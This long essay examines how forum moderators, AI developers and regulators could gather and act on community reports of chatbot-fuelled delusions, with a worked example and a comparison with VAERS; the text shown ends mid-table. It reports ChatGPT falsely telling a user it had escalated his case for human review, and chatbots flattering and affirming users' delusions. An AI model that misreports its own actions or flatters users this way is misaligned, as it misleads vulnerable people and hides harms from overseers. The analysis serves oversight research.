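Suppose a man called Martin joins a forum for AI enthusiasts and posts 3,000 words on a theory of consciousness that he developed with a chatbot. People do real mathematics and science with chatbots, so this alone isn't a sign of illness. The moderator sees that AI wrote most of the post, which the forum's rules forbid, and that it includes a phrase about "the lattice waking" that two other newcomers have used this month. She removes the post, sends Martin the usual note about AI-written text and adds the case to the tally.

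The next night he posts four times between two and five in the morning. He writes that he has left his job, that the chatbot has warned him of danger, and that anyone who doubts him has been sent to stop him. Some members start making jokes. The moderator now has reason to worry about him, whatever the explanation, and she also has a forum to run. She hides the posts and the jokes, and writes to him privately under her own username:

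> We have removed your posts because this forum doesn't host long texts written with a chatbot. We can't judge your theory or your health. Other people have had very similar conversations with chatbots and later came to doubt them. One of them tells his story at the link below. If you aren't sleeping or feel in danger, please talk to someone you trust or to a doctor today.

If Martin had written that he intended to kill himself or hurt someone, she would have skipped most of this, given him an emergency number and alerted the site's staff at once.

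He replies with a 2,000-word rebuttal that the chatbot evidently wrote. She doesn't answer it. After checking with a colleague, she bans him for 30 days, tells him the date the ban ends, and explains that he can appeal to the colleague. The tally now shows a second removal for the same account, so nobody counts him as two people.

Nine days later his sister writes to the moderators. She has seen the message on his phone and wants to know what he posted. The moderator can't send her private records but can tell her about the support group's channel for relatives and suggest she save the conversations in case a doctor asks for them. The sister knew her brother wasn't sleeping, but until now she had blamed his job.

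In many cases the moderators would never hear from him again or know whether their message had helped. Here, Martin appeals in the fourth week of his ban, says he has been in hospital, and asks the moderators to delete his posts and lift the ban early. The second moderator agrees to both without asking for medical proof. The posts are permanently deleted, but the monthly total still includes one person, the chatbot's name and a phrase that three strangers had in common.

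## What can fairly be asked of unpaid moderators

Martin's case would have taken his forum's moderators several hours of unpaid work. Whether it is fair to ask them to help oversee AI companies as well depends partly on how much they already do.

### The work moderators already do

Matias (2019), in *The Civic Labor of Volunteer Moderators Online*, drew on a sample from over 52,000 subreddits and more than a dozen interviews to ask what moderation means and whom it is for. Earlier researchers had treated moderation separately as unpaid labour for a company, as participation in civic life, or as rule by a small group. Matias considers all three together as "civic labor". The description matters because moderators are both citizens helping their neighbours and unpaid workers for a company. It is reasonable to ask a citizen to pass on a warning, but the same request looks like exploitation if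 it saves a company the cost of staff.

Li, Hecht and Chancellor (2022), in *Measuring the Monetary Value of Online Volunteer Work*, put a price on the labour in four steps:

1. They obtained private logs from 126 subreddits, which recorded what over 900 human moderators did and when they finished each action.
2. They counted the time since the moderator's previous action as the length of the new one, if the gap was 60 seconds or less. After a longer gap, they used that moderator's median time for the same type of action.
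3. They worked out how logged time related to public information, such as how often a moderator posted comments with an official badge. Applying this to all 21,522 active moderators on Reddit gave 466 hours of work a day in 2020.
4. They multiplied the hours by $20, the median hourly rate of US content moderators on the freelance marketplace UpWork:

466 × 365 × $20 ≈ $3.4 million a year

This was 2.8% of Reddit's revenue in 2019. At $6 an hour, the median rate for moderators in the Philippines, the same work is worth about $1 million.

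The total comes to only 78 seconds a day for each active moderator, but Li and colleagues present it as a minimum. The logs don't record time spent answering members' messages, debating decisions with colleagues or building bots. The 60-second limit also undercounts slow, careful reading, which would make up most of the work of oversight. If a moderator spends 20 minutes reading Martin's theory and then removes it with one click, the method counts less than a minute.

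The work is also unevenly divided. In the sample, the busiest tenth of moderators did 68% of it, logging between 3 and 40 minutes a day. *‘Custodian of Online Communities’* (Tabassum, Mackey and Lerner, 2024) reports that moderators interviewed in an earlier study said they spent two to three hours a day. Any new task would probably fall on the few people who already do most of the work.

Li, Hecht and Chancellor showed in *All That's Happening behind the Scenes* (2022) that about 40% of human moderators' actions left practically no public trace. Many of these were approvals of posts and comments, which moderators made almost as often as removals.

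AI has added to moderators' work since 2020. Moderators interviewed by Lloyd and colleagues said that AI-written posts had increased it, partly because such text is hard to recognise. AI companies' use of Reddit has already given the moderators of r/biohackers another job, which is dealing with covert advertising aimed at chatbots. They responded by banning new standalone posts about peptides and hormone therapy and confining those subjects to weekly threads, Tech Newsday reported in *Reddit moderators say companies are using fake posts to influence AI search* (2026).

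### Burnout and harassment

*Why Do Volunteer Content Moderators Quit?* (2022) surveyed people who had moderated Facebook groups or subreddits. It linked psychological distress to struggles with other moderators, harmful behaviour by team leaders and a lack of time. Overseeing AI would take more of moderators' time and give teams more decisions to argue about.

Asking volunteer moderators to watch for AI harms could expose them to more distressing material. *Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review* (2025) reports that companies have spent tens of millions of dollars on settlements with paid moderators diagnosed with post-traumatic stress disorder. Paid moderators may see such material all day, so their experience doesn't show how often volunteers become ill. But a volunteer who reads a suicidal member's chat log at home has no employer to limit the hours or provide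 counselling.

Some members harass moderators. Tabassum and colleagues analysed 115 discussions of hate and harassment from two forums where Reddit moderators help one another. In one discussion, a moderator described a user whose account name combined a colleague's name with an obscenity. The user attacked every comment she made and threatened to escalate until she deleted her account. The researchers chose discussions about abuse, so they can't show how common it is. But a moderator known to report members' conversations to OpenAI would be an obvious target, both for people who believe a chatbot is divine and for those who fear losing a companion.

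### What an oversight role would add

The time needed depends on how much each report must contain. In 2025, LessWrong counted about eight posts a day on conscious or "emergent" chatbots. Ten minutes of paperwork for each would take 80 minutes a day, twice the most that anyone in the busiest tenth of Li and colleagues' sample logged. A 30-second tally entry for each would add four minutes a day.

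Moderators can record that a member reported leaving a job or not sleeping for three days, but judging severity is harder. Stating on a form whether a member is psychotic means making a diagnosis, and scoring severity from one to five is much the same. The organisation that receives the report should judge severity, since it can employ clinicians and compare cases.

A developer investigating a reported fault will also ask the moderator for the date, the model's name and the exact wording of its replies. The moderator may not have these, and Reddit's rules may forbid sharing the contents of private records. The developer should accept an incomplete report and not expect the moderator to press the member for more details.

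A moderator's legal risk would depend on the country and on what the moderator had agreed to do. Passing on an identifiable person's health information could breach privacy law, and a false accusation against a company could prompt a legal threat. Someone who had accepted a duty to report might also face blame after a death. Even a small legal risk could deter a volunteer who can't afford a lawyer, as it deterred the administrator of the London cycling forum.

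### Permission, invitation and duty

Permission means that moderators may report a suspected harm without losing their position. This requires little of them, but Reddit would have to state that its ban on unapproved agreements does not cover such reports and say which records moderators may share. Developers would benefit from the reports, but that alone doesn't make permission exploitative. Someone who tells a manufacturer about a dangerous heater also helps the manufacturer, but mainly wants to protect other people.

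An invitation to send reports is a request for unpaid work, and few moderators may accept it. When Li and colleagues invited 400 randomly chosen subreddits to share their logs for research, 36 (9%) agreed, although a bot would collect the logs and the researchers had promised to protect the data. Some of the others may never have read the message. A developer that invited forums to send reports should expect similar gaps and should not assume that forums that send nothing have seen no harms.

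The objection that developers profit from free safety work has more force here. If every volunteer stopped reporting, the developer should lose only some extra warnings. If it would no longer know whether its chatbot was harming people, it has moved part of its own job onto volunteers. An acceptable invitation would limit the time involved, let moderators stop without giving a reason, and commit the developer to answering them. The developer would also keep its paid monitoring at full strength.

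A duty to report AI harms would make refusal a breach of the rules. Moderators on Reddit already have something close to a duty, since the company expects them to make "a concerted effort to remove and report violating content" (*AB 587 Terms of Service Report*, 2024). But this concerns posts in the forum they chose to run, under the rules of the site that hosts it. A duty to report AI harms would make them answerable for a product that another company designed and sells.

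A duty to report AI harms would be a poor way to correct the unevenness of voluntary reports, which come from the most concerned forums and so partly reflect their moderators' enthusiasm. It might produce a more even picture, but moderators afraid of penalties could report everything, stop reading suspicious posts closely or resign. Regulators could instead require developers to sample forums and investigate complaints, which would place the cost on companies with staff and revenue. In an emergency, such as a member announcing plans for suicide, moderators should try to get help as anyone else should, but that doesn't give them a broader duty to monitor AI safety.

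### Payment and independence

Paying moderators answers part of the objection about free labour and could also allow a wider range of people to help. An essay on the sociology website The Society Pages argues that many passionate people can't lead online communities because they can't afford to work for nothing, and that even a few dollars an hour would be worthwhile. This would matter for oversight because volunteers with spare time may not notice or understand the harms that poorer users suffer.

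Paying moderators need not be expensive. One hour a week at $20 comes to $1,040 a year, so a developer could pay a moderator in each of 500 forums for about $520,000 a year. Independence is a more serious obstacle than cost. A moderator who relies on that income has a reason to keep the developer happy, perhaps by sending a warning privately and not making it public. Paying for each report would create the opposite problem by rewarding false alarms.

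Lloyd and colleagues offered moderators $20 gift cards for interviews. The researchers had no stake in any chatbot, and the moderators were free to draw their own conclusions. A larger scheme could likewise pay moderators a fixed rate for their time, through a body that developers don't control. Li and colleagues suggest that governments could tax companies according to how much volunteer work they depend on, and fund independent auditors to measure it. A similar charge on AI developers could fund the payments to moderators without letting any developer choose who gets paid.

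Training and priority access create weaker forms of dependence. A developer's course could teach moderators to recognise a suicidal message, but it might also teach them to look only for harms the company has already named. The r/accelerate moderators noticed their members' delusions without a company's list of harms. A named contact at the company would help an urgent report reach the right person, which is also the idea behind the EU's trusted flaggers. However, the company could withdraw that contact to punish public criticism. Moderators who accept either benefit should tell their members and remain free to publish any warning they send to the company.

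Developers can also run the forum themselves. OpenAI's discussion board carried one of the posts that linked GPT-4o's flattery to messages about being "divine", so a company forum can produce a useful signal. But the company can also decide what stays visible. This arrangement may become more common on Reddit. *At Mod World, Reddit’s CEO Just Gave Brands More Reasons To Build* (Csutoras, 2026) argues that the plans chief executive Steve Huffman presented at Reddit's event for moderators give companies a stronger reason to set up their own subreddits. If an AI developer does so, reports from its subreddit should state who pays the moderators, and no one should count those reports as independent oversight.

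Moderators of independent subreddits still depend on Reddit, which has its own interests. It sells content to OpenAI and Google and is suing Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity, according to Scott's *Reddit mods*. If a moderator needs Reddit's approval for a reporting arrangement, Reddit may have to decide whether to help expose faults in the product of a customer or of a company it is suing. No evidence shows that Reddit has blocked or encouraged a report because of these interests. A published rule that applied equally to all developers would make such favoritism harder.

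### Members' privacy

Someone who posts in a forum that he believed a chatbot loved him is usually asking other members for advice or company. If a moderator sends the post to a developer, it becomes safety data, and its new readers may keep it for years. He might object to this even though anyone could already read the post.

Tabassum and colleagues removed usernames and most subreddit names, paraphrased every quotation and kept the collected data private, although their university's ethics board had decided that the study was outside its remit. Lloyd and colleagues went further with the moderators they interviewed, asking each to approve the quotations before publication.

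A forum would give proper notice by telling members what moderators record, who receives it and how to object. The notice should appear where people write their posts, since few read a page of rules. It would be enough for sharing a simple monthly total, but it would not count as consent to pass on someone's story, particularly if that person first came to the forum during a crisis.

Consent should be specific to the material and the recipient. A member may agree to send a chat log to a university but not to the company that made the chatbot. Moderators should wait to ask until the person is well enough to understand the request, and accept a refusal without asking why. A relative can describe what she saw but can't consent to the release of another adult's conversations.

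Anonymity is particularly hard to protect when a report goes to the developer. Removing a username may hide a person from the public, but OpenAI could search its own records for a distinctive sentence and find the account. This might help it diagnose the fault, but it might also lead it to restrict the account of someone who only wanted to warn others. A moderator asking for consent to share a report should explain this possibility.

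Paraphrasing reduces the risk but can destroy evidence. In the example of Martin, the phrase "the lattice waking" mattered because three strangers had used it. Moderators could pass on a phrase once several apparently unconnected people have posted it, and leave out each person's story. In a small forum, even a total can identify someone if members know who disappeared that month. Combining it with totals from other forums would make that less likely.

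Moderators need privacy too. Several who considered joining Li and colleagues' research asked for confirmation that only the research team would see their logs. The researchers note that the time and type of an action might identify a moderator even without a name. A public record of who reported which case would also make moderators easier to harass.

### AI moderation on Reddit

In August 2026 Reddit announced a wider release of Rules Hub, which uses language models to decide whether a post breaks the intent of a subreddit's rule. Its predecessor, Automod, mostly matches words and patterns. *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules* (Horne, 2026) explains that moderators still write the rules. They can have Rules Hub send a suspect post to their review queue, filter it or remove it automatically, and can read logs explaining its decisions. Reddit tested it with moderators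 from over 700 communities and made it available to new subreddits, but said it was not ready to replace existing systems in larger or more complicated communities.

How the moderation software is set determines what volunteers notice. If it sends posts about conscious chatbots to the queue, moderators may see cases that a keyword filter would have missed. If it removes them automatically, a moderator may have to read the log to notice that three strangers used the same phrase. Reddit's site-wide systems remove some posts even earlier. Engadget reported in July that these systems were acting on violations in under five seconds, and that enforcement against hate and violence covered all English text. They could remove a threat made by someone in a delusional crisis before a volunteer saw it.

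Rules Hub could also improve the tally. Moderators can test a rule on old posts before turning it on, which might show whether a pattern existed before they started looking for it. They would need to check a sample by hand, because the software will make mistakes and a change in the underlying model could raise or lower the count even if members' behaviour stayed the same.

Some moderators were hostile to Rules Hub. Scott quotes one who wrote that "Automod is load bearing" and that Rules Hub could enforce only two of their subreddit's eight rules. Another told Reddit to stop fixing things that weren't broken. These are individual complaints, but Reddit's vice-president for community conceded that Rules Hub was "not even close" to replacing Automod, though that remained the goal. 9to5Mac read the announcement as a hint that moderators would eventually have to use the new AI. Reddit promised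 to leave existing enforcement in place until it had tested replacements with moderators, according to The Next Web's *Reddit’s new Rules Hub uses AI to enforce moderation by intent* (2026).

Reddit is also restricting outside programs' access to the site and moving them to its own developer platform. Moderators who want a bot to keep an anonymous tally may therefore have to build it there, under Reddit's terms.

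Automation may give volunteers more time for cases like Martin's, but they could easily still be overworked. Bots already performed 73% of the logged actions in Li and colleagues' 2020 data. A team that can't review every post about a conscious chatbot could let Rules Hub remove those posts. Each week, the team could then read ten of the removed posts at random, along with any that members appeal. This might take half an hour a week and would give the team some chance of spotting a new phrase.

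## How AI developers can collect and act on community reports

A warning from volunteers is useful only if it reaches somebody at the developer who can act on it. Allan Brooks, who now moderates the Human Line Project's support group, tried to give OpenAI such a warning in 2025 and failed several times.

### A report that went nowhere

Brooks, who runs a small business in Canada, spent about 300 hours talking to ChatGPT, which convinced him that he had discovered a powerful mathematical formula and that the world's fate depended on him, according to *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation shows how quickly* (Nolan, 2025). Once he realised none of it was true, he wanted OpenAI to fix the fault before it hurt anyone else. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later read the whole conversation with Brooks's permission. His *Practical tips for reducing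 chatbot psychosis* (2025) describes what happened when Brooks asked ChatGPT to report itself.

ChatGPT replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally right now". When Brooks doubted this, it insisted that it had triggered a review manually. When he asked for an update a few hours later, it said the conversation was awaiting human review as a "high-severity incident". ChatGPT had made all of this up. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT could not request a human review or see whether the company's automatic systems had flagged anything. Adler had worked at OpenAI for four years, yet ChatGPT was so convincing that he wondered whether it had gained this ability since he left.

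Falsely confirming that a report has arrived is worse than not confirming it, because the person may stop trying to send it. Brooks kept trying. He wrote to OpenAI's support team, describing a "severe psychological impact" and offering the full transcripts. After an automated screening message, the company explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him and the information it stored about him. He wrote again, asking for the safety or legal team, and received general advice about chatbots' mistakes and the thumbs-down button. He sent a third message with files of excerpts and got no better response.

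Adler acknowledges that OpenAI receives an enormous number of questions and that many support staff are not equipped to help people in crisis. But Brooks had said plainly that he was reporting psychological harm, so staff could have seen without clinical training that his message should go to another team.

OpenAI could also have checked his account with classifiers it had developed and published in its research with MIT. These programs label messages for signs of trouble, such as excessive agreement. Futurism reported that when Adler ran them on the transcript, they labelled more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages as "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% as affirming that Brooks was unique. Without figures for ordinary conversations, it is hard to know how unusual these results were, but they would have been a good reason for a person to read the transcript. OpenAI told Nolan that the conversations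 involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved the chatbot's responses to distress. This did not explain why its support team had failed to pass on the report.

### What developers offer now

ChatGPT users can report any reply by clicking the thumbs-down button under it and selecting "Safety or Legal concern". OpenAI also has a web form, and both are for content that may break OpenAI's terms of use or the law. A reply that encourages a delusion may do neither, so a worried relative could reasonably conclude that the form isn't meant for their concern. People who contact support instead start with a virtual assistant, and a human may join if it can't resolve the issue, according to OpenAI's *How can I contact support?*.

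If a community member posts a public link to a ChatGPT conversation, anyone, including a moderator, can report it without signing in, according to OpenAI's *How do I report harmful or illegal content in a shared link?* A screenshot alone gives the company much less information.

Users can report Claude's replies to Anthropic with the thumbs-down button, or by email if the replies are erroneous, biased or offensive. *Report, block, and remove content from Claude* asks people who report safety issues to include "enough detail for us to replicate the issue". A researcher can provide that, but a woman who has read a few messages on her husband's phone probably can't. Mistral AI, a French developer, requires the web address of the content.

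Developers have better arrangements for security researchers. In March 2026, OpenAI began rewarding people who find certain safety faults, such as text that takes control of an AI agent (OpenAI, 2026). It may also reward reports of other faults that lead directly to user harm, case by case, if it can take a specific step to fix them. Its older programme for security vulnerabilities had rewarded 409 findings since April 2023, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

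*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found the same imbalance when it compared 12 systems for reporting AI faults, four of them run by developers. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran one for security vulnerabilities, and all three had procedures for sharing reports with other organisations and for making them public. The fourth, OpenAI's form for reporting harmful content, had neither procedure.

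### Pooling reports about one system

Better forms would have helped Brooks, but a company that handles each complaint separately can still miss what the complaints have in common. Aggregated individual reporting, which Dai and colleagues proposed, is meant to find these patterns. Dai and colleagues define it by three parties:

- The **evaluated system** is the product that the reports are about, such as ChatGPT or a bank's lending algorithm.
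- The **affected population** is everyone who may report, which can include users' relatives or people whose loan applications the algorithm rejected.
- The **administrator** is the organisation that collects the reports and decides what they show.

In this process, people report specific experiences, the administrator pools the reports over time to assess the system, and certain results lead to action. In Dai and colleagues' example for ChatGPT, users would submit transcripts with their own comments. If the reports showed widespread dangerous sycophancy, OpenAI would restore the earlier model and investigate why its tests had missed the problem.

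Many existing schemes lack one of these steps. A database of AI incidents reported in the news covers too many different systems to assess any one of them, and bug bounty programs usually handle each fault separately.

The choice of administrator affects both what the scheme can discover and what it can change:

| Administrator | What it can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Compare reports with product updates, collect more data and repair the system | Can define the problem too narrowly, ignore the results or hide them |
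| A customer, such as a hospital | Change how its own staff use the system and press the supplier for repairs | Sees only its own users and can't change the model |
| An outsider, such as a charity or public body | Publish findings, apply pressure through the press and support legal action | Has little information beyond the reports and may run out of money |

Organisations that buy AI tools can collect unusually good evidence about them. Dai and colleagues describe a hospital system that gathered doctors' comments on an AI scribe, a program that writes up appointments. The hospital system also had the scribe's text and a record of the doctors' edits, so it could see exactly what they had changed. Most people who use a chatbot at home have no such organisation between them and the developer.

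Projects run by outsiders can also succeed. FairFare collected data on ride-hailing drivers' pay that helped drivers organise and led to new legislation. But UberCheats, another tool for drivers, no longer exists, and Dai and colleagues warn that many outside projects close when their funding ends. The Human Line Project already collects reports and can publicise a pattern in them, but it can't change a chatbot itself.

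The developer is best placed to find and repair a fault, but is a poor choice as the only holder of the reports. An outsider with copies can at least ask the developer what happened to them.

### One form, several recipients

FLARE-AI is free, open-source software for sending such copies. Longpre and colleagues designed it to address three problems with current reporting channels. First, the channels are so hard to find that even experienced AI researchers often didn't know where to send a report. Second, each organisation collects different information and uses different categories, so completing one form hardly helps with the next. Third, recipients don't normally pass reports on, so a person who finds a flaw in several companies' models must contact each one.

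The form begins with three yes-or-no questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the form directs the person to the proper authorities and does not accept a report, because even possessing the evidence can be illegal. The answers to the other two questions determine which questions follow.

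A report form has as many as 30 fields, but only six are compulsory. The core fields cover the system, the type of flaw, a description, its effects and the date. People can add steps to reproduce the flaw, files, and a session identifier, which helps the developer find the conversation in its records. They rate severity separately for individuals and for society, because a flaw such as sycophancy can seem minor in one conversation but do serious harm across millions.

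FLARE-AI then produces a flaw report in a standard format that other programs can read. If the report names a particular model, the software suggests sending it to the model's developer, relevant incident databases and organisations that coordinate repairs. It sends the report to the recipients the reporter chooses, through an automatic connection or an official email address. Reporters can also download the report and send it themselves. The software keeps no copy by default.

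A forum moderator could report a whole pattern on one FLARE-AI form, since it has a field for how common the flaw is. But FLARE-AI only delivers reports, which is the first of the three steps in aggregated individual reporting. Each recipient still has to pool the reports and decide what to do about them.

There is little evidence yet of how well FLARE-AI works in practice. Security researchers tried early versions by reporting real flaws they had found, and the team fixed problems they pointed out, such as confusing terms and missing "unknown" options. However, how easily experienced security researchers can use the form is a poor guide to how a frightened relative would manage. Longpre and colleagues leave to future research the question of whether FLARE-AI increases the number of reports or speeds up repairs. They consulted 49 experts from developers, universities, safety groups and similar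 organisations, but forum moderators were not one of the groups.

### Forty posts about medication

The following case shows what a developer could do with reports from communities. All its numbers are illustrative.

Suppose a developer releases a new model on 1 June. By 14 June, moderators of three forums have sent the developer 40 posts reporting that the model endorses stopping prescribed medication.

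The developer first removes posts that don't add a new case. Ten posts show the same screenshot, so the developer keeps one. Five more are second posts by people who had already described the same conversation, and four discuss the subject without describing a case. That leaves 22 separate events. Software can group similar posts, and security researchers consulted about FLARE-AI suggested comparing their meaning, because a search for exact copies would miss posts with slightly different wording. A person should still check the groups, because software may group reports from two strangers who received the same sentence from the chatbot, and those are separate cases.

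Next, the developer has to find out which model was involved. It asks the 22 people, through the moderators, for the date, the product they used and, if they agree, a session identifier. Thirteen reply. Two of them had used another company's chatbot, so 11 cases involve the new model. The developer keeps the nine unanswered cases on file because those reports may still be true.

The developer then tries to reproduce the fault. Staff write 20 realistic situations based on the reports and put each one to the old and new models 50 times, which gives 1,000 replies per model. Clinicians judge the replies without knowing which model wrote them. They count a reply as faulty only if it supports stopping a drug without medical advice, because helping someone follow a doctor's plan to come off a drug is a good answer. Staff also repeat the test at the end of long, friendly conversations, where the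 fault may be worse.

| Replies that endorse stopping medication | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Short conversations | 4 of 1,000 | 31 of 1,000 |
| Long conversations | 10 of 1,000 | 80 of 1,000 |

The new model is about eight times as likely as the old one to give a dangerous answer, although it usually gives a safe one. OpenAI's bounty for hijacked agents requires an attack to work at least half the time. A developer that applied the same standard to medical advice would dismiss a fault like this one. Developers also shouldn't close a report if their tests find nothing, since the fault might appear only after weeks of conversation.

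The developer's own logs show how many people the fault has reached. OpenAI already uses automated tools to detect harmful content in ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*. In this case, software finds 60,000 conversations with the new model about stopping a prescribed drug, and a classifier flags 2,400 of them. Reviewers read 200 of the flagged conversations at random, with names removed, and confirm the fault in 120, or 60%. They also read 500 of the 57,600 unflagged ones and find one that the classifier missed. The estimated total is

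2,400 × 0.60 + 57,600 × 1/500 ≈ 1,555

or 2.6% of the 60,000 conversations. The second part of the sum rests on a single conversation, so the true total could be several hundred higher. The same search of the two weeks before the release gives 0.4% for the old model.

These figures supply the denominator that the forums lacked. For each of the 11 confirmed reports, there were about 140 conversations with the same fault. The developer should also count people, since one person may ask several times and the rate can vary considerably with the unit counted. For example, Raicu notes that OpenAI estimated possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of weekly users but only 0.01% of messages.

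The developer should set its threshold for action before it sees the results, or it will be tempted to choose one that lets it keep the new model. Its rule might be to investigate after five separate reports of dangerous medical advice, and to withdraw the model if tests confirm the fault and the logs show at least twice the old rate. Here the rate is 6.5 times as high, so the developer must withdraw the model. The rule would also have started the investigation at the fifth report, perhaps in the first week, instead of at the fortieth post. An alert from a monitoring algorithm could also start an investigation. Less serious faults could have a higher threshold, while a single credible report of a death should be enough.

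On 17 June the developer restores the old model. Reviewers read the rest of the flagged conversations so that the company can warn the people who received the bad advice, some of whom may have acted on it. It also writes to the three forums:

> You sent us 40 posts about our new model and medication, describing 22 separate events. We found that the model supported stopping a prescribed drug without medical advice in about 2.6% of conversations on the subject, compared with 0.4% for the previous model. We have restored the previous model and are warning the people affected. We could not trace nine of the 22 events. Anyone who has stopped taking a drug should speak to a doctor or pharmacist before restarting it.

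In this reply, the developer gives the moderators a result to show their members and admits what it could not establish. The reply also lets the moderators object if, for example, someone receives the same advice from the restored model.

### How such a scheme can fail

A developer might train its model on the reports by rewarding replies that attract fewer complaints. This would repeat the mistake of OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which relied partly on users' ratings. It could favor flattery over good advice, because users probably won't complain about being flattered but may well complain about being urged to see a doctor. The risk is real because OpenAI and Anthropic both use the thumbs-down button for reports as well as ratings.

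Developers can learn from reports without counting every complaint against the model. In the medication case, staff could train a fix on some of the 20 situations and test it on the rest. If they used all 20 for both, the model might learn to handle only those 20.

Developers may treat complaints as a public relations matter. OpenAI gave Fortune a statement about its work with mental health experts, but it answered Brooks's own emails with advice on personalising ChatGPT. One case doesn't show how the company handles most reports, and successful ones rarely become news. Still, a useful measure would be how many reports of serious harm reach the safety team within a day when no journalist is involved. Support staff would only need to recognise subjects such as suicide, psychosis or medication and pass the message on, without deciding whether the report was true.

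A developer that relies on community reports may serve the loudest groups first. The three forums in the example had moderators willing to collect posts, which other forums may lack. Dai and colleagues cite research showing that different groups report different problems at different rates. They also warn of coordinated complaints, like the campaigns that flood a product with bad reviews. A developer can reduce both problems by using the number of posts only to decide how soon to investigate a fault, and ranking faults by severity and by how often they appear in its logs, in every language it serves.

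Rules against nuisance reports can also exclude people. Anthropic may stop processing notices from users who often submit "manifestly unfounded" ones, although it warns them first. A company needs some protection against spam, but a man in a delusional crisis might send 30 strange messages before a sensible one. A person should read his latest message before the company blocks him.

Developers can publish figures that readers can't interpret. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter, but it gave no baseline for comparison (Rijo, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, 2026). Readers therefore can't tell whether violence, detection or the company's willingness to refer cases to the police had increased. OpenAI has also promised a Community Safety Report in 2027 (Constantin, *ChatGPT teen safety*, 2026).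 It will cover the second half of 2026, including work on preventing violence and how well the company's safeguards work (Sina, *OpenAI将于2027年初发布首份安全报告*, 2026). The report could include what users reported and what OpenAI did about it, but the announced subjects don't require that.

In December 2025, 42 US state attorneys general wrote to 13 AI companies about sycophantic and delusional replies, according to PYMNTS's *Dozens of State AGs Demand AI Companies Fix ‘Delusion’ Outputs by Chatbots* (2025). 9to5Mac reported that they wanted companies to publish logs showing incidents and how quickly the companies responded, and to notify users who had received dangerous content. In the medication case, a useful log entry would give the dates of the first report and the fix, the number of separate events, the rates before and after the fix, and the number of people warned.

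### What an outsider can check

The easiest check is to ask a chatbot whether it can report a conversation to its developer, and compare the answer with the company's help pages. Anyone can do this after each new release, and it would have exposed the false promise that ChatGPT made to Brooks. Testers should also ask the question at the end of a long, emotional conversation, because a chatbot that answers accurately at the start may not do so later.

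Forums can keep their own record of the reports they send, with the date, the subject and the reply. If three forums sent a developer 40 posts about medication in a month and none appear in its published log for that month, the log is incomplete. Several forums could combine their records to compare how quickly different developers respond, without publishing any member's story.

Researchers can also repeat the tests. They could put the 20 situations to the public version of the model to see whether the repair worked. To confirm that the fault was new, they would need the old model, so developers should keep withdrawn versions available for research. With users' consent, outsiders can run published classifiers on transcripts, as Adler did.

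People outside the company can't repeat the search of the logs. The figure of 1,555 conversations depends on the developer's software, its reviewers' judgement and its honesty about both. An independent auditor could check the figure by drawing a new random sample of the logs inside the company and having other clinicians judge it. A developer could invite an audit, but a company with something to hide would have little reason to.

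## How regulators can use community reports

A regulator can order an audit that a developer would otherwise refuse, but it first needs a reason to suspect a problem. Forum reports could supply that reason. US agencies already collect reports from the public about vaccines and about banks, and they handle the two kinds very differently.

### Pooling complaints or passing them on

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the FDA jointly run the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which pools reports of health problems that followed a vaccination. Anyone can submit a report, whether or not the vaccine caused the problem. Dai and colleagues, who used VAERS as one of their models, explain that its staff look for problems reported more often than their usual frequency would predict. Staff then investigate the vaccine and the problem, and notify the people concerned.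 They don't try to determine what made any one person ill.

Under its long-standing procedure, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau sends a customer's complaint to the bank or lender, which normally has 15 days to respond and up to 60 in harder cases. The bureau publishes complaints in a database without verifying the facts. It leaves out customers' names and includes a customer's own account if the customer agrees.

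Allan Brooks would have done better with the bureau's method. A public body could have sent his transcripts to OpenAI with a deadline for responding. But forwarding his complaint would not by itself have revealed that other people had similar conversations. A system that pooled complaints could have revealed this, but it might still have left Brooks without an answer. AI oversight needs both functions, and a published complaint database helps combine them because outsiders can search it for patterns. Such a system also needs a government that wants to run it, and in 2025 the Trump administration tried to dismiss most of the bureau's staff.

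### What pooling revealed about myocarditis

The United States began giving mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 in December 2020. By spring 2021, VAERS was receiving reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, mostly in young men and within days of a second dose. A doctor with one such patient couldn't have known whether the vaccine had caused it, because viral infections also cause myocarditis. In June, the FDA added a warning to the vaccines' fact sheets, while the CDC continued to recommend vaccination.

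Oster and colleagues (2022) later examined the reports in the medical journal *JAMA*. By the end of August 2021 VAERS had received 1,991 reports of myocarditis after an mRNA vaccine, of which 1,626 met the medical definition. Americans had received about 354 million doses, which gives an average of

1,626 / 354 ≈ 4.6 cases per million doses

Among boys aged 16 and 17 who had received a second Pfizer dose, the rate was 105.9 per million, or 23 times the average. This was visible in VAERS because each report included the person's age, sex and which dose they had received. The total alone would have badly understated the risk to teenage boys. A reporting form for chatbots that left out the user's age or the model version could hide a similar concentration of harm.

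A single VAERS report, however, does not prove that a vaccine caused harm. Almost a fifth of the myocarditis reports did not meet the definition, either because the person had something else or because the report lacked necessary details. Among so many vaccinated people, some would have developed myocarditis that week anyway. The evidence for a link was that there were more confirmed cases than expected, and that they clustered in one group shortly after one dose.

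Coincidence would be an even bigger problem with chatbots. If 25 in every 100,000 people developed psychosis each year for reasons unrelated to AI, that would include 225,000 of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users, or more than 4,000 a week, and all of them would have used ChatGPT recently. A regulator could receive thousands of sincere reports about a chatbot that had never made anyone ill. A sudden rise just after an update would be better evidence, especially if it affected only people who used the updated model. The regulator would also need to know how many people had been exposed. Health authorities had that number for vaccines, but only the developer has it for a chatbot.

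### What a moderator can report under the new laws

Suppose that a moderator of a support forum learns that six members have gone into hospital with delusions in the weeks after a chatbot update. As of December 2026, the main new AI laws in California, New York and the EU offer the moderator little:

| Law | Can the moderator report? | Would the six cases qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Almost certainly not |
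| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Almost certainly not |
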